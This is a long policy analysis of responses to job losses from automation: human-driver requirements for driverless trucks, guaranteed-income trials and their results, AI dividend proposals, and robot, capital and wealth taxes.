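Any law that requires a driver on board comes close to banning driverless freight, because the owner has to pay for both the software and the person. At Aurora's target price, with a driver on median pay and the truck costs used earlier, a mile would cost:

$0.85 for the software + $0.73 for the driver + $0.40 for the truck = $1.98

An ordinary truck with the same driver costs $1.13 a mile. The automated truck also could not make up the difference by running longer hours if the person on board had to stop and rest. The debate over these laws is therefore mostly about whether to delay the technology.

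The Teamsters publicly argue that a trained person in the cab makes the truck safer, because they can take over when the software fails, put out warning signs and help after a crash. How much safer depends on what the person does. A law that only required someone in the cab might do little, since that person could be an observer like Aurora's, who had no responsibility to operate the truck. It is also hard to stay alert for hours while a machine drives.

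Opponents of a delay reply that it would lead to more deaths if the software drives better than people. About 100,000 long-haul drivers together cover 10 billion miles a year. At 1.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, they would be involved in 170 fatal crashes. If driverless trucks covered those miles with a fatal crash rate a quarter lower or higher, the total would change by about 43 a year. Even good software could prevent only some of these crashes, because many are the fault of someone in a car. Driverless trucks have covered too few miles to show whether they are safer than human drivers. This uncertainty supports allowing a small number of trucks under close supervision, since neither a ban nor a rapid rollout would produce good evidence safely.

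A yearly limit on new driverless trucks would protect workers better than a temporary ban meant to give them time, especially if the limit were tighter for less-than-truckload carriers, where fewer people leave each year. In the federal model, about 58,700 long-haul drivers leave the occupation each year, so companies could add roughly 26,000 driverless trucks a year, each covering the miles of 2.25 drivers, without layoffs. Aurora's installer expects to equip about 1,000 a year at first. A temporary ban now would delay the trucks while they are too few to cause many layoffs, and could end just as factories were able to build them in large numbers.

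Delaying self-driving trucks also means giving up their savings, which are $0.10 to $0.37 a mile on the earlier figures, depending on what drivers cost. At 100,000 miles a year, keeping one long-haul driver's job therefore costs shippers and their customers $10,000 to $37,000 annually. A heavy-truck driver who moves to delivery work loses about $14,700 a year in pay, so at the lower saving the delay costs less than the harm it prevents. At the higher saving, it would be cheaper to let the trucks run and pay the driver the full $14,700, which would leave more than $20,000. Compensation is the better option in that case only if someone actually pays it, and no law requires anyone to.

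The best argument for requiring human drivers in trucks is that it would give drivers bargaining power. West Coast dockworkers won $29 million because they had work rules that employers wanted to remove. Truckers have nothing similar to trade. If California had enacted its human-driver bills, the Teamsters could have offered to support a repeal in return for severance pay, early retirement or a share of the savings. But most truckload drivers have no union, so any payments would have reached them only if the legislature had written them into law.

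A rule in only one state would also protect fewer jobs than it seems to. A load from Dallas to Los Angeles travels about 1,400 miles, only about 230 of them in California. A company could send the truck to a depot just outside the state without a driver, then hire someone there to drive the rest of the way. The long-haul driver would still lose the work, though California truckers might gain some shorter trips.

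Not all unions join the Teamsters in opposing new rules. The Transport Workers Union's statement *Surface Transportation Reauthorization bill is a Massive Victory for Workers* calls the federal bill "a massive win for workers" because it would set a safety standard before automated vehicles go into service and would keep people able to intervene. The union's concerns include transit buses, motorcoaches and school buses, which the bill treats more cautiously than ordinary freight trucks. It would require a person on school buses and let the department add requirements for other buses.

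The developers Aurora and Kodiak also praised the bill, but for a different reason. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, welcomed the prospect of a comprehensive federal framework. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026), an op-ed from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the California lawsuit. It argues that the Teamsters have adapted to new technology in the past and calls the union's new course "obstructionist."

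Owner-operators have more to lose than employed drivers because they usually have no unemployment benefits and may still owe money on a truck. In principle they could buy a driverless truck themselves, but the federal model assumed that the technology would at first add $100,000 to a truck's price. A large fleet can borrow that money and keep the truck busy far more easily than someone who owns one truck. The proposed grants would pay for training, which doesn't help an owner-operator pay off a loan.

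## Unconditional cash payments

Unconditional cash means regular payments with no work requirement. Unlike a training grant, the money can be spent on anything, including a truck loan. A universal basic income goes to everyone, while a guaranteed income goes to a chosen group, such as people on low incomes. Most American trials have tested guaranteed income. In the most thorough American trial, recipients spent more and worked slightly less, and neither their health nor the quality of their jobs improved for long. One year of paying every adult $1,000 a month would cost about 200 times as much as a one-time payment of $50,000 to each of 300,000 displaced drivers.

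### From Andrew Yang's campaign to AI dividends

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur, ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of $1,000 a month for every American adult. He argued for it partly because of the threat to truck drivers, saying in 2018 that self-driving vehicles could put a million of them out of work within a few years. His number was too high, since it exceeds any of the counts of long-haul drivers, and his timing was too early, since driverless freight did not begin until 2025.

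Yang left the race in February 2020. The next month Congress approved pandemic payments of $1,200 for most adults, and two later rounds brought the total to as much as $3,200 per adult.

The debate has since moved from trucks to artificial intelligence. In August 2026, Yang proposed $15,000 for families (Scripps News, *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy*, 2026). Several heads of AI companies also favor some kind of payment, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), written for a network that campaigns for basic income. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks long-term income support will probably be necessary if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers. Elon Musk predicts a "universal high income." Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that he no longer thought fixed cash payments would be enough on their own, and that people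 should own a share of the wealth AI creates.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a similar payment in a bill that would give the public half of the largest American AI companies through a fund worth about $7 trillion (McNeal (2026), *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). A 5 percent dividend would come to $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 per person, a twelfth of what Yang promised each adult. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, also campaigned on an "AI dividend" in 2026 (Knight (2026), *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). A rival bill would instead spend AI tax revenue on jobs in construction, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov (2026), *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

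### How the OpenResearch trial worked

Altman announced in 2016 that he wanted to fund a basic income trial because he expected technology to eliminate "traditional jobs," according to CBS News. Two nonprofit organizations carried out the resulting trial, the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study, around Dallas and Chicago from November 2020 to October 2023.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 whose household income was no more than three times the federal poverty line. A lottery assigned 1,000 of them to receive $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which gave them a reason to keep answering surveys. The larger payment raised average household income by about 40 percent, from about $29,900.

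Most recruits came through mailings offering "$50 or more" a month, so people did not join in the hope of $1,000. The researchers combined surveys, employers' reports to the state, and time diaries kept on a phone app. About 96 percent of participants answered the final survey, an unusually high rate.

### Work and pay

The table shows the main results. The last column gives a range of about two standard errors either side of each estimate, the usual margin for chance.

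| Outcome | Average with $50 a month | Effect of $1,000 a month | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| Hours worked per week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Hours worked per week, with partner | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
| Wages and salary per year | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
| Household spending per month | $4,169 | +$284 | +$188 to +$380 |

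The employment figure combines two sources with different results. Employment fell by 2.3 percentage points in participants' survey answers and by 6.6 points in employers' reports. Employers' reports leave out most gig work and self-employment, but the researchers found no sign that recipients had moved into either.

Recipients' own income from all sources other than the payments fell by about $1,800 a year, and their households' income fell by about $3,200. These losses equal 16 and 28 cents, respectively, for each extra dollar they received. The household figure is less certain. The survey answers alone showed a loss of $4,300, which Vivalt and colleagues scaled down because people report income less accurately when asked for a single total.

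The effect grew during the trial and then shrank near the end, when recipients began searching harder for work. Single parents who received $1,000 were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than other single parents and worked 2.8 fewer hours a week, while OpenResearch's *Key Findings* report no statistically significant effect on everyone else. People in their twenties and people without a degree also seemed to reduce their work more. The trial was too small to make these comparisons reliable.

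### Job search and training

Supporters of cash payments hope that recipients will use the money to hold out for a better job. Recipients did take longer to find work, with spells without a job lasting an average of 0.8 months longer than the 7.8 months in the other group. They were more likely to have applied for a job recently, but sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months, compared with an average of 5.5. The difference in the number of applications could be chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested.

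The longer search didn't lead to better jobs. Hourly wages were 13 cents lower, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. The researchers also asked about benefits, schedules, stress and prospects for promotion, and found no overall improvement.

The money also did not lead to many more qualifications. People in their twenties seemed to get slightly more education and older people slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but the trial found no clear increase in the number who did, though the true increase could be as large as 2.5 points. Economists who predicted the results beforehand were roughly right about work but expected larger gains in wages and training.

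Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Caring for children took up no more of their time than before.

### Spending, savings and health

The spending figure is probably too low, because people forget purchases when they fill in surveys. A separate paper on the same trial estimates the increase at about $310 a month, mostly on food, rent and transportation (Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets*). Higher spending and lower earnings together account for only about half of the payments. Bartik and colleagues think most of the rest was spending the surveys missed.

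After three years, recipients had somewhat more in the bank but also owed more, partly on cars. Their net worth was an estimated $1,000 lower than the comparison group's, although the uncertainty range includes a gain of up to $5,700.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients felt much less stress and had less trouble affording food in the first year, but both gains had disappeared by the end of the study. Recipients used hospitals and dentists more and spent about $20 a month more on medical care. Neither blood tests nor participants' own ratings showed an improvement in physical health. The researchers could rule out gains of more than 0.02 standard deviations on their combined measure, equivalent to 0.3 points on an IQ scale. Deaths were too rare to measure the effect on them well, and the estimate is compatible with a fall of as much as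 79 percent.

People in the $1,000 group were also more likely to report a disability, at a rate 4.2 percentage points above the other group's 31 percent. This may be because they saw doctors more often and so received more diagnoses. The gap was no longer statistically significant by the final survey.

Both sides have overstated these findings. FGA, a conservative think tank that wants states to ban such programs, says the payments had no impact or did harm in every category, but recipients spent more, and their stress and hunger eased in the first year. Gerena (2024), in *How a Sam Altman-backed study into guaranteed income was widely misinterpreted*, objects that news coverage treated the results as proof of stereotypes about poor people. But recipients did work less, and they did not use the extra time for training or a better job.

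### Other trials

American cities and charities ran at least 122 guaranteed income pilots between 2017 and 2025. Only 30 of them assigned payments at random and reported effects on employment, according to *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. On average, these 30 pilots raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points. The four largest, which include the OpenResearch trial, lowered it by 3.2 percentage points.

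The larger trials are more reliable. Half of the 30 trials paid no more than 151 people. If a trial pays 151 people and compares them with 175 others, and about half of each group has a job, its standard error is about 5.5 percentage points. It would then show an increase in employment almost a quarter of the time even if the payments reduced employment by 4 points. Many pilots also lost touch with participants, 37 percent of them on average. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a memo from a group that has funded pilots, concludes that cash strengthens employment, but it draws on more than 40 pilots of mixed quality, some without random assignment.

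One of the four large trials, in Compton, California, gave households about $500 a month. *The Design and Impact of Cash Transfers* (Balakrishnan, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that recipients' income from other sources was $333 a month lower than the comparison group's, although the overall amount they worked had not changed.

### Alaska's dividend and the experiments of the 1970s

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund built with oil money. In 2019 it was $1,606, or about $134 a month. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had similar job markets before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, though more people worked part time. One explanation is that residents spent the dividend locally and so created work for others. But Corinth and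 Mayhew cite another study that found men's work fell about 1.5 percent for every 10 percent increase in income.

The dividend provides the best evidence on a permanent payment to a whole population, but it is less than a seventh of what Yang proposed and too small to let many people leave a job.

Between 1968 and 1980, the federal government tested larger payments in four experiments with negative income taxes, which give the full amount to people with no earnings and reduce it as they earn more. If the payment shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned, a worker who earns an extra $1,000 ends up with only $500 more. Recipients therefore had two reasons to work less, the extra income and the smaller reward for earning, whereas an unconditional payment gives people only the first. Most of the experiments found modest reductions in work, larger for wives than for husbands.

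Their data were poor. Vivalt and colleagues list faulty random assignment, different dropout rates in the two groups, and underreported income. Early results also suggested that the payments broke up marriages, and this finding damaged political support for the payments. The OpenResearch trial found no effect on divorce.

### What the trials cannot show

Few people in the trials resembled a displaced factory worker or truck driver. The average participant in the OpenResearch trial was 30 years old, about two-thirds were women, and 58 percent had a job when it began. The payment of $12,000 a year added 40 percent to participants' low incomes, but it would replace only about a fifth of the pay of a 50-year-old heavy-truck driver who lost a job at the median wage of $58,640. The trials tested whether people with little money work less when they receive extra money. Displaced workers have just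 lost income, and may search for work just as hard with the payment as without it.

The payments were also temporary, and participants knew when they would end. Someone with a steady job has little reason to quit for three years of payments, so a permanent income might reduce work more. Research on American lottery winners suggests the same, finding that earnings fell by about 52 cents for each extra dollar of income. But lottery winners are richer on average than the participants, and their prizes are often much larger. A permanent payment might also make people more willing to take a two-year course, because they would still have the money if the new career failed.

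Nobody paid higher taxes to fund the trials, but a national program would need very large tax increases. These would leave many workers no better off and reduce what they keep from each extra hour of work.

Finally, the trial could not measure how paying everyone would affect local wages, rents or prices, because it had only a thousand recipients among millions of people. If every adult in Dallas had $1,000 more a month, landlords might raise rents and shops might hire. The trial also began during the pandemic, when the government was sending households other money, though most of the data come from 2022 and 2023.

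### What universal and targeted payments cost

The cost of a universal payment follows from the number of adults:

260 million adults × $1,000 × 12 months = $3.12 trillion a year

That is a little under half of everything the federal government spends. Targeted payments cost far less:

| Payment | Recipients | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a month to every adult | 260 million | $3.12 trillion a year |
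| $50,000 once to each displaced driver | 300,000 | $15 billion in total |
| $50,000 once to every heavy-truck driver, displaced or not | 2.2 million | $110 billion in total |
| $50,000 once to every long-serving worker who loses a job, in any industry | 1.1 million a year | $55 billion a year |

The universal program would spend $15 billion in less than two days. Even a badly run program that gave $50,000 to every heavy-truck driver would cost less than 4 percent of one year of universal payments. So although deciding who has lost a job to a machine is difficult, that alone is not a good reason to pay everyone.

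The gap is smaller than the table suggests, because much of the universal payment would return to the government as tax. Take three invented people who earn nothing, $60,000 and $120,000, and suppose a 20 percent tax on earnings pays each of them $12,000:

| Earnings | Tax | Payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $12,000 | +$12,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| $120,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 | −$12,000 |

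In this example, the program spends $36,000 but moves only $12,000 from one person to another, so its net cost is a third of its total spending. Yang's plan would also have saved money by making people choose between the payment and some existing benefits. The person in the middle of the example gains no income but keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar earned. The effect on work depends on that tax rate as well as on the payment.

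Universal payments would also reach poor families, unpaid carers and students, few of whom have lost a job to a machine. Someone who wants to end poverty may think the payments are worth $3 trillion, but they are an expensive way to compensate workers displaced by automation.

### Arguments for paying everyone

Neither a universal payment nor aid for everyone who loses a job, such as general wage insurance, requires people to prove why they lost it. But only a universal payment would reach people employers never hired and drivers who quit because pay had fallen.

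An unconditional cash payment would cover the self-employed, who usually have no unemployment benefits. An owner-operator with no loads to haul would receive $12,000 a year, which is 30 percent of the $40,000 in fixed truck costs assumed earlier. Congress could cover these workers more cheaply by extending unemployment benefits to them.

Supporters also expect cash to give workers bargaining power. A driver who can pay the rent without the next load can refuse one with an unpaid six-hour wait, and a striker with $1,000 a month can hold out longer. Most truckload drivers have no union, so this would matter more to them than to dockworkers. The OpenResearch trial found no gain in wages or conditions, which is evidence against the idea. But only one applicant in thousands had the extra money, so an employer could hire somebody else. No trial has tested payments to every applicant, which might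 force employers to raise wages or might let them offer less because workers could live on lower wages.

Another argument for cash payments is that businesses need customers. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, cites the writer Martin Ford, who argues that if jobs stop providing people with money, something else must, or businesses will have nobody to sell to. This makes sense if automation removes a large share of all wages, but it is a weak argument for acting now, while at most a few thousand self-driving trucks are on order and factories employ about as many people as they did in 2013. Taxing people who would have spent the money to fund the payments would also cancel part of the boost to spending.

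### Arguments against, and the replies

Cost is the objection most likely to stop a universal payment. Supporters reply, correctly, that the net cost is lower and that a smaller payment would cost proportionally less. But a payment of $100 a month would still cost $312 billion a year and would do little for a displaced machinist.

Critics also warn that people will work less, and the trials support them. Roosevelt Institute's *No Strings Attached*, a review of three earlier American programs, called such objections more myth than evidence, but it came out before the OpenResearch results. But the effect is small. Luke Shaefer, who studies poverty at the University of Michigan, called the trial's effects on employment modest, according to United for Impact's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*. Vivalt and colleagues calculate that the government would lose about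 4 cents in tax for each dollar it paid out. On payments of $3.12 trillion, that would be about $125 billion a year, and probably more, because better-paid people pay higher tax rates. If machines remove many jobs, a fall in the number of people looking for work would do less harm than it does today.

A third objection is that everyone gets the same amount, so the people who lose most would get too little. Long-serving men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39 percent less than expected in the first year. On a salary of $60,000, that is $23,400, about twice the $12,000 annual payment. But such a worker's loss averaged $4,900 to $12,900 a year over twenty years, so the payment would cover all or nearly all of it before any extra tax.

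Whether a lump sum or a universal payment is worth more to a displaced driver depends on the driver's age. A lump sum of $50,000 equals 50 months of the universal payment at $1,000 a month. A driver who loses a job at 45 would collect more from the universal payment by age 50, but would have to get through the worst years before then. A 62-year-old driver with a truck loan would usually be better off with the lump sum.

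The last objection is that money can't replace a job. Death rates rise after job loss even in countries where the state provides health care. Cash might reduce the harm from lost income, but the trials give little reason to expect it to reduce the rest. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial reported greater well-being in the first year but no difference afterward.

Supporters answer that the payment doesn't stop anyone from working. According to OpenResearch, recipients came to see work as more important. A reporter who followed people receiving about $1,300 a month in the San Francisco Bay Area told Marketplace that the money paid for "little things" that don't show up in economic data but mattered greatly to them. But unlike those recipients, a 55-year-old welder whose trade has disappeared has not chosen how much to work, and may want another job more than a monthly payment.

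## Taxes on robots and on capital

One popular proposal is to fund payments to displaced workers by taxing robots or the people who own them. A robot tax raises the price of machines that replace workers, either directly or by removing a tax break for buying them. Taxes on capital apply to profits, dividends and gains in share prices, whether or not they come from automation. Economists have found a reasonable case for a small robot tax, but it would raise little money. Larger sums would have to come from taxes on capital, which might lead people to invest less in American businesses.

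### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea has a reputation for introducing the first robot tax, but its 2017 change only reduced a subsidy. Companies that bought equipment to automate their work could subtract 3 to 7 percent of its cost from their corporate tax bill. The Korea Times' *Don’t tax the robot* (2025) gives the rates before and after the change:

| Company size | Credit before | Credit after | Extra cost of $1 million of equipment |
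|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3% | 1% | $20,000 |
| Mid-sized | 5% | 3% | $20,000 |
| Small | 7% | 7% | $0 |

For a large company, equipment became about 2 percent more expensive. The whole credit was due to expire at the end of 2017 (Yoon 2017, *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'*), and the government proposed extending it to the end of 2019 at the lower rates. Companies therefore got less than before, but more than if the credit had lapsed. In 2019 the government expanded the list of eligible equipment, according to ETNews.

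The label probably stuck because people were already arguing about robot taxes. In February 2017 Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, said that a robot doing a factory worker's job should pay similar tax, with the money going to retraining. The European Union adopted a resolution against a robot tax, also in February 2017. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called Gates's argument "profoundly misguided" because a high enough tax would stop companies from making robots. By August 2026 Gates was suggesting a tax on AI tokens, the small pieces of text or data that a model processes, according to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*.

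### American proposals

Congress has never passed a robot tax. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), the report from Senator Bernie Sanders's office that used ChatGPT to forecast job losses, proposed one for large corporations. It also proposed ending fast tax write-offs for equipment, and estimated that this change would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years.

The main bills of 2026 concentrate on AI companies and data centers. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes a tax that would rise with unemployment. Bramwell (2026), in *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*, and Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, cover several others:

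| Sponsor | What the proposal would tax | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | Large AI companies, on the tokens they sell or their AI revenue, whichever is higher | Public jobs in construction, child care and elder care |
| Kelly | AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies | Worker programs and higher unemployment benefits |
| Wyden | Data center operators' receipts | Mainly people harmed by AI's economic effects |
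| Salinas | Data centers' electricity, at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Housing, public lands and infrastructure |
| Sanders | Half the stock of large AI companies, once | A public fund that pays dividends |

Most of these taxes would not apply to the machines that replace welders and truckers. A car plant could install a hundred more robot arms and owe nothing extra. The Sanders bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. If Aurora counted as one and each truck brought in the $400,000 a year the company expects, it would need about 500 trucks to reach that threshold.

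*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options that apply more directly to factories and trucking, including taxes on robots, layoffs, robotaxis and the money robots earn. A mileage charge on driverless trucks would be easy to collect. At $0.10 a mile, it would raise $10,000 a year for each driver replaced, about two-thirds of the $14,700 that a heavy-truck driver loses by moving to delivery work. But on the earlier cost figures, that charge would cancel the entire saving from replacing a driver on median pay, so carriers paying modest wages would have no financial reason to switch.

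### Why standard theory says not to tax machines

The usual argument against robot taxes comes from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. They showed that if a government can set its other taxes well, it should tax what people earn or buy and leave businesses free to produce in the cheapest way. Taxing a machine used in production makes the country poorer, which leaves less to share.

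In a hypothetical economy, robots raise total income by $50 million a year. The robots' owners, engineers and customers gain $90 million, and welders lose $40 million. The gains and losses are proportional to the number of robots, and the table excludes any revenue from the robot tax.

| Policy | Owners, engineers and customers | Welders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, no compensation | +$90 million | −$40 million | +$50 million |
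| Robots, with $40 million paid to welders | +$50 million | $0 | +$50 million |
| A tax that halves the number of robots | +$45 million | −$20 million | +$25 million |

Both groups do better with compensation than with the robot tax.

The compensation row unrealistically assumes that the government knows who lost and by how much, and that it can collect $40 million without discouraging anyone from working. Trade Adjustment Assistance struggled to identify the workers whom imports had harmed. The government can't identify the losers through the income tax either, because a welder whose pay has fallen to $45,000 owes the same as a shop manager who always earned $45,000. Higher taxes on well-paid people also reduce what they keep from extra work.

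A robot tax avoids some of this by keeping up the demand for welders, which raises their pay before any income tax applies. It still wastes some output, but a small tax wastes very little. Suppose a country would install 1,000 robots, each costing $50,000 a year and doing one person's job. The savings from each robot range evenly from nothing to $10,000 a year.

| Tax on robots | Robots not installed | Savings lost | Lost savings per job kept |
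|---|---|---|---|
| 2% ($1,000) | 100 | $50,000 | $500 |
| 20% ($10,000) | 1,000 | $5 million | $5,000 |

The higher tax keeps ten times as many jobs but costs a hundred times as much. A small tax stops only the robots that would barely have saved money.

### How high and how long

In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked out formulas for the best tax rate on robots. They assume that the government can tax robots and labor income but cannot directly compensate each person who loses out. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* puts their estimate at 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, under current income taxes. Werning said that they had started with "all the potential ingredients for this to be a big tax."

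A one-time tax of 1% to 3.7% on a $130,000 Atlas would be $1,300 to $4,810. Hyundai expects each Atlas to earn back $65,000 a year, so even the higher tax would delay the payback by less than a month. Assuming a price of $100,000 each, the tax on the 38,500 robots installed in the United States in 2025 would have raised $39 million to $142 million, compared with the $441 million that Trade Adjustment Assistance spent in 2021.

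Costinot and Werning also found that the best tax rate on robots may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises. Their work therefore gives little support for starting with a low tax and raising it as more robots are installed.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, in *Should Robots be Taxed?* (2022), conclude that the best policy is to tax robots while current routine workers are still in the labor force and to stop when they retire. In their model, people choose their skills when they are young, and workers already in routine jobs can no longer move to other kinds of work. A permanent tax would keep routine pay higher and so encourage young people to train for jobs that machines can do. For a welder who is 45 today, the tax would last about twenty years.

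The history of telephone operators fits this model fairly well, since the older women suffered most. The assumption is less plausible for trucking, where many young people without degrees would have to accept lower pay elsewhere.

The case for a robot tax also depends on what other taxes the government can use. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that combining a robot tax with a more progressive version of the current income tax would reduce inequality but also substantially reduce output. A redesigned income tax would reduce inequality with a smaller loss of output. If the government instead added an equal payment to everyone, taxing robots would be worthwhile as long as automation remained partial.

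### How American law taxes workers and machines

Both studies ask whether a robot tax would share income more fairly. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, asked whether existing taxes already push companies to automate too much. They added up the taxes on each kind of income and compared them with the rates that would be best in their model:

| | Labor | Equipment and software |
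|---|---|---|
| 2000 | | About 20% |
| 2010s | 25.5% to 33.5% | 10% |
| After the 2017 tax law | | 5% |
| Best rates in the model | 18.2% | 26.7% |

About half of the fall in the tax on equipment came from rules that let companies deduct its cost sooner.

A gap this wide can make a wasteful machine profitable. In this example, a worker would do a job for $45,000 a year after tax, and a robot that does the same job uses up $55,000 a year in power, repairs and wear:

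| | Worker | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before tax | $45,000 | $55,000 |
| Tax (28% of the total for labor, 5% for the robot) | $17,500 | $2,900 |
| Cost to the company | $62,500 | $57,900 |

The company saves $4,600 a year by buying the robot, even though the robot costs $10,000 more than the worker, excluding taxes. The government loses $17,500 in tax on the worker and collects only $2,900 on the robot, and that lost revenue covers both the extra $10,000 and the company's saving. With a 20 percent tax on both, the worker would cost $56,250 and the robot $68,750, so the company would keep the worker.

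The example assumes that the worker stops working, as most people who lost jobs in robot-exposed areas did. If the worker quickly found an equally well-paid job, they would keep paying $17,500 in tax, and the robot would be worth buying.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that moving to the best rates would raise employment by 4 percent, or roughly six million jobs at today's level. If Congress left the other taxes alone, the best automation tax would be about 10 percent. Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10 percent. This tax would stop the robot in the example, which saves the company 7 percent, and would raise employment by 1.1 percent. A general tax on machinery would work less well, because it would also raise the price of machines for jobs that no person could do as cheaply, such as stamping car doors.

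Later tax laws have maintained the gap. The 2017 law let companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it, a rule called expensing, and the 2025 law made this permanent. The Sanders staff report estimates that the 2025 expansion of such breaks will cost more than $360 billion over ten years.

Expensing can eliminate the corporate tax on an ordinary investment. A company that buys a $100,000 machine and immediately deducts the full price at the 21 percent corporate rate saves $21,000 in tax, so its net investment is $79,000. If the machine earns $10,000 a year, the company keeps $7,900 after tax. That is 10 percent of $79,000, the same return as with no tax.

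### Whether the tax gap is real

Free-market critics say there is no gap. The Tax Foundation points out that companies already deduct wages in full when they pay them, and that the 2025 law only gave short-lived equipment the same treatment. Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that the capital rate in the study is low largely because expensing postpones a company's taxes.

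At least when a company pays cash, its own tax bill does not favor a machine over an employee. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) compares a company that spends $500,000 over ten years on a machine with one that spends the same on an employee. Deducting the machine immediately saves $105,000 in tax. Deducting the wages saves $10,500 a year, worth about $81,000 today at 5 percent interest. But the machine's $24,000 advantage arises only because the company borrowed to buy it and took the deduction before paying most of the price. A company that paid cash would take the deduction when it spent the money, as it does with wages.

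The critics leave out the taxes that workers pay. Workers owe income and payroll taxes on their wages every year, while shareholders can often put off tax on their gains and then pay a lower rate. So a gap probably remains, though it is smaller than the one between 5 percent and 25.5 to 33.5 percent.

The best tax rates are less certain than the gap. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the share of returns that investors keep increases the supply of capital by 0.67 percent. In *Discussion of “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”* (2020), Eric Zwick, an economist at the University of Chicago, cited an estimate of 6 to 14 percent, which would make high taxes on capital much more damaging. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that such estimates measure how companies respond to a temporary tax break, not how much people save over the long run.

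Their own paper also cites contrary evidence. Counties whose industries gained a lot from faster write-offs had 2 percent more employment than counties that gained little, with no change in wages. That comparison covers every kind of equipment, so it supports the view that tax breaks for equipment in general create local jobs, but it is weak evidence about robots.

### Taxing profits, capital gains and wealth

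Taxes on capital don't require a definition of a robot. They also slow automation less than a robot tax of the same size would, because they apply to every kind of investment.

Much of the gain from automation goes to shareholders through rising share prices, and under current law they owe no tax on the increase until they sell. If someone's shares rise in value from $10 million to $110 million and the owner dies without selling, nobody ever pays income tax on the $100 million increase. Wamhoff and colleagues describe a bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would tax very wealthy people on such increases every year. Other bills would tax high-income households' gains at the same rates as wages, or make it harder for companies to report their profits in low-tax countries.

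A wealth tax is a yearly charge on everything a person owns above some threshold. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed one in 2026 partly in response to AI, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). A 2 percent wealth tax takes 40 percent of the return on an investment that earns 5 percent a year. The tax would also require officials to value private companies every year. Wyden's bill avoids this by letting owners of such assets pay when they sell, with an extra charge.

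Some economists would not tax productive investment at all. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, expect the main burden of taxation to move away from labor as AI reduces demand for workers. They would separate services that people consume from capital that businesses use to produce, so a household robot that cleans the kitchen might be taxable while a factory robot that welds car doors might not. This follows Diamond and Mirrlees closely, so displaced welders would benefit only from how the government spent the tax revenue.

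Choi and Connell, in a paper excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *AI Deceleration or Acceleration by Taxation* (2026), propose taxing automation when real wages fall and subsidizing it when they rise. In their model, any fixed tax does serious harm if AI turns out to mostly help workers, and any fixed subsidy does harm if AI mostly replaces them. But real wages also fall for other reasons, such as inflation, and the rule would then tax automation that had not caused the drop. Casar's bill has a similar weakness, because its tax would rise in an ordinary recession.

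### A public fund that owns shares

Senator Sanders's bill would have the largest AI companies pay their tax in stock, which would go into the public fund for the proposed dividend of about $1,000 a person. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from the senator's office, a seven-member commission, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to separate the two.

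The dividend would be difficult to pay because, as Ramzanali notes, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are not profitable and have little to distribute. The fund would probably have to sell some shares each year to raise the cash. If share prices halved, the payment would fall to about $500. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear such a loss, but people who relied on the payment would lose money too.

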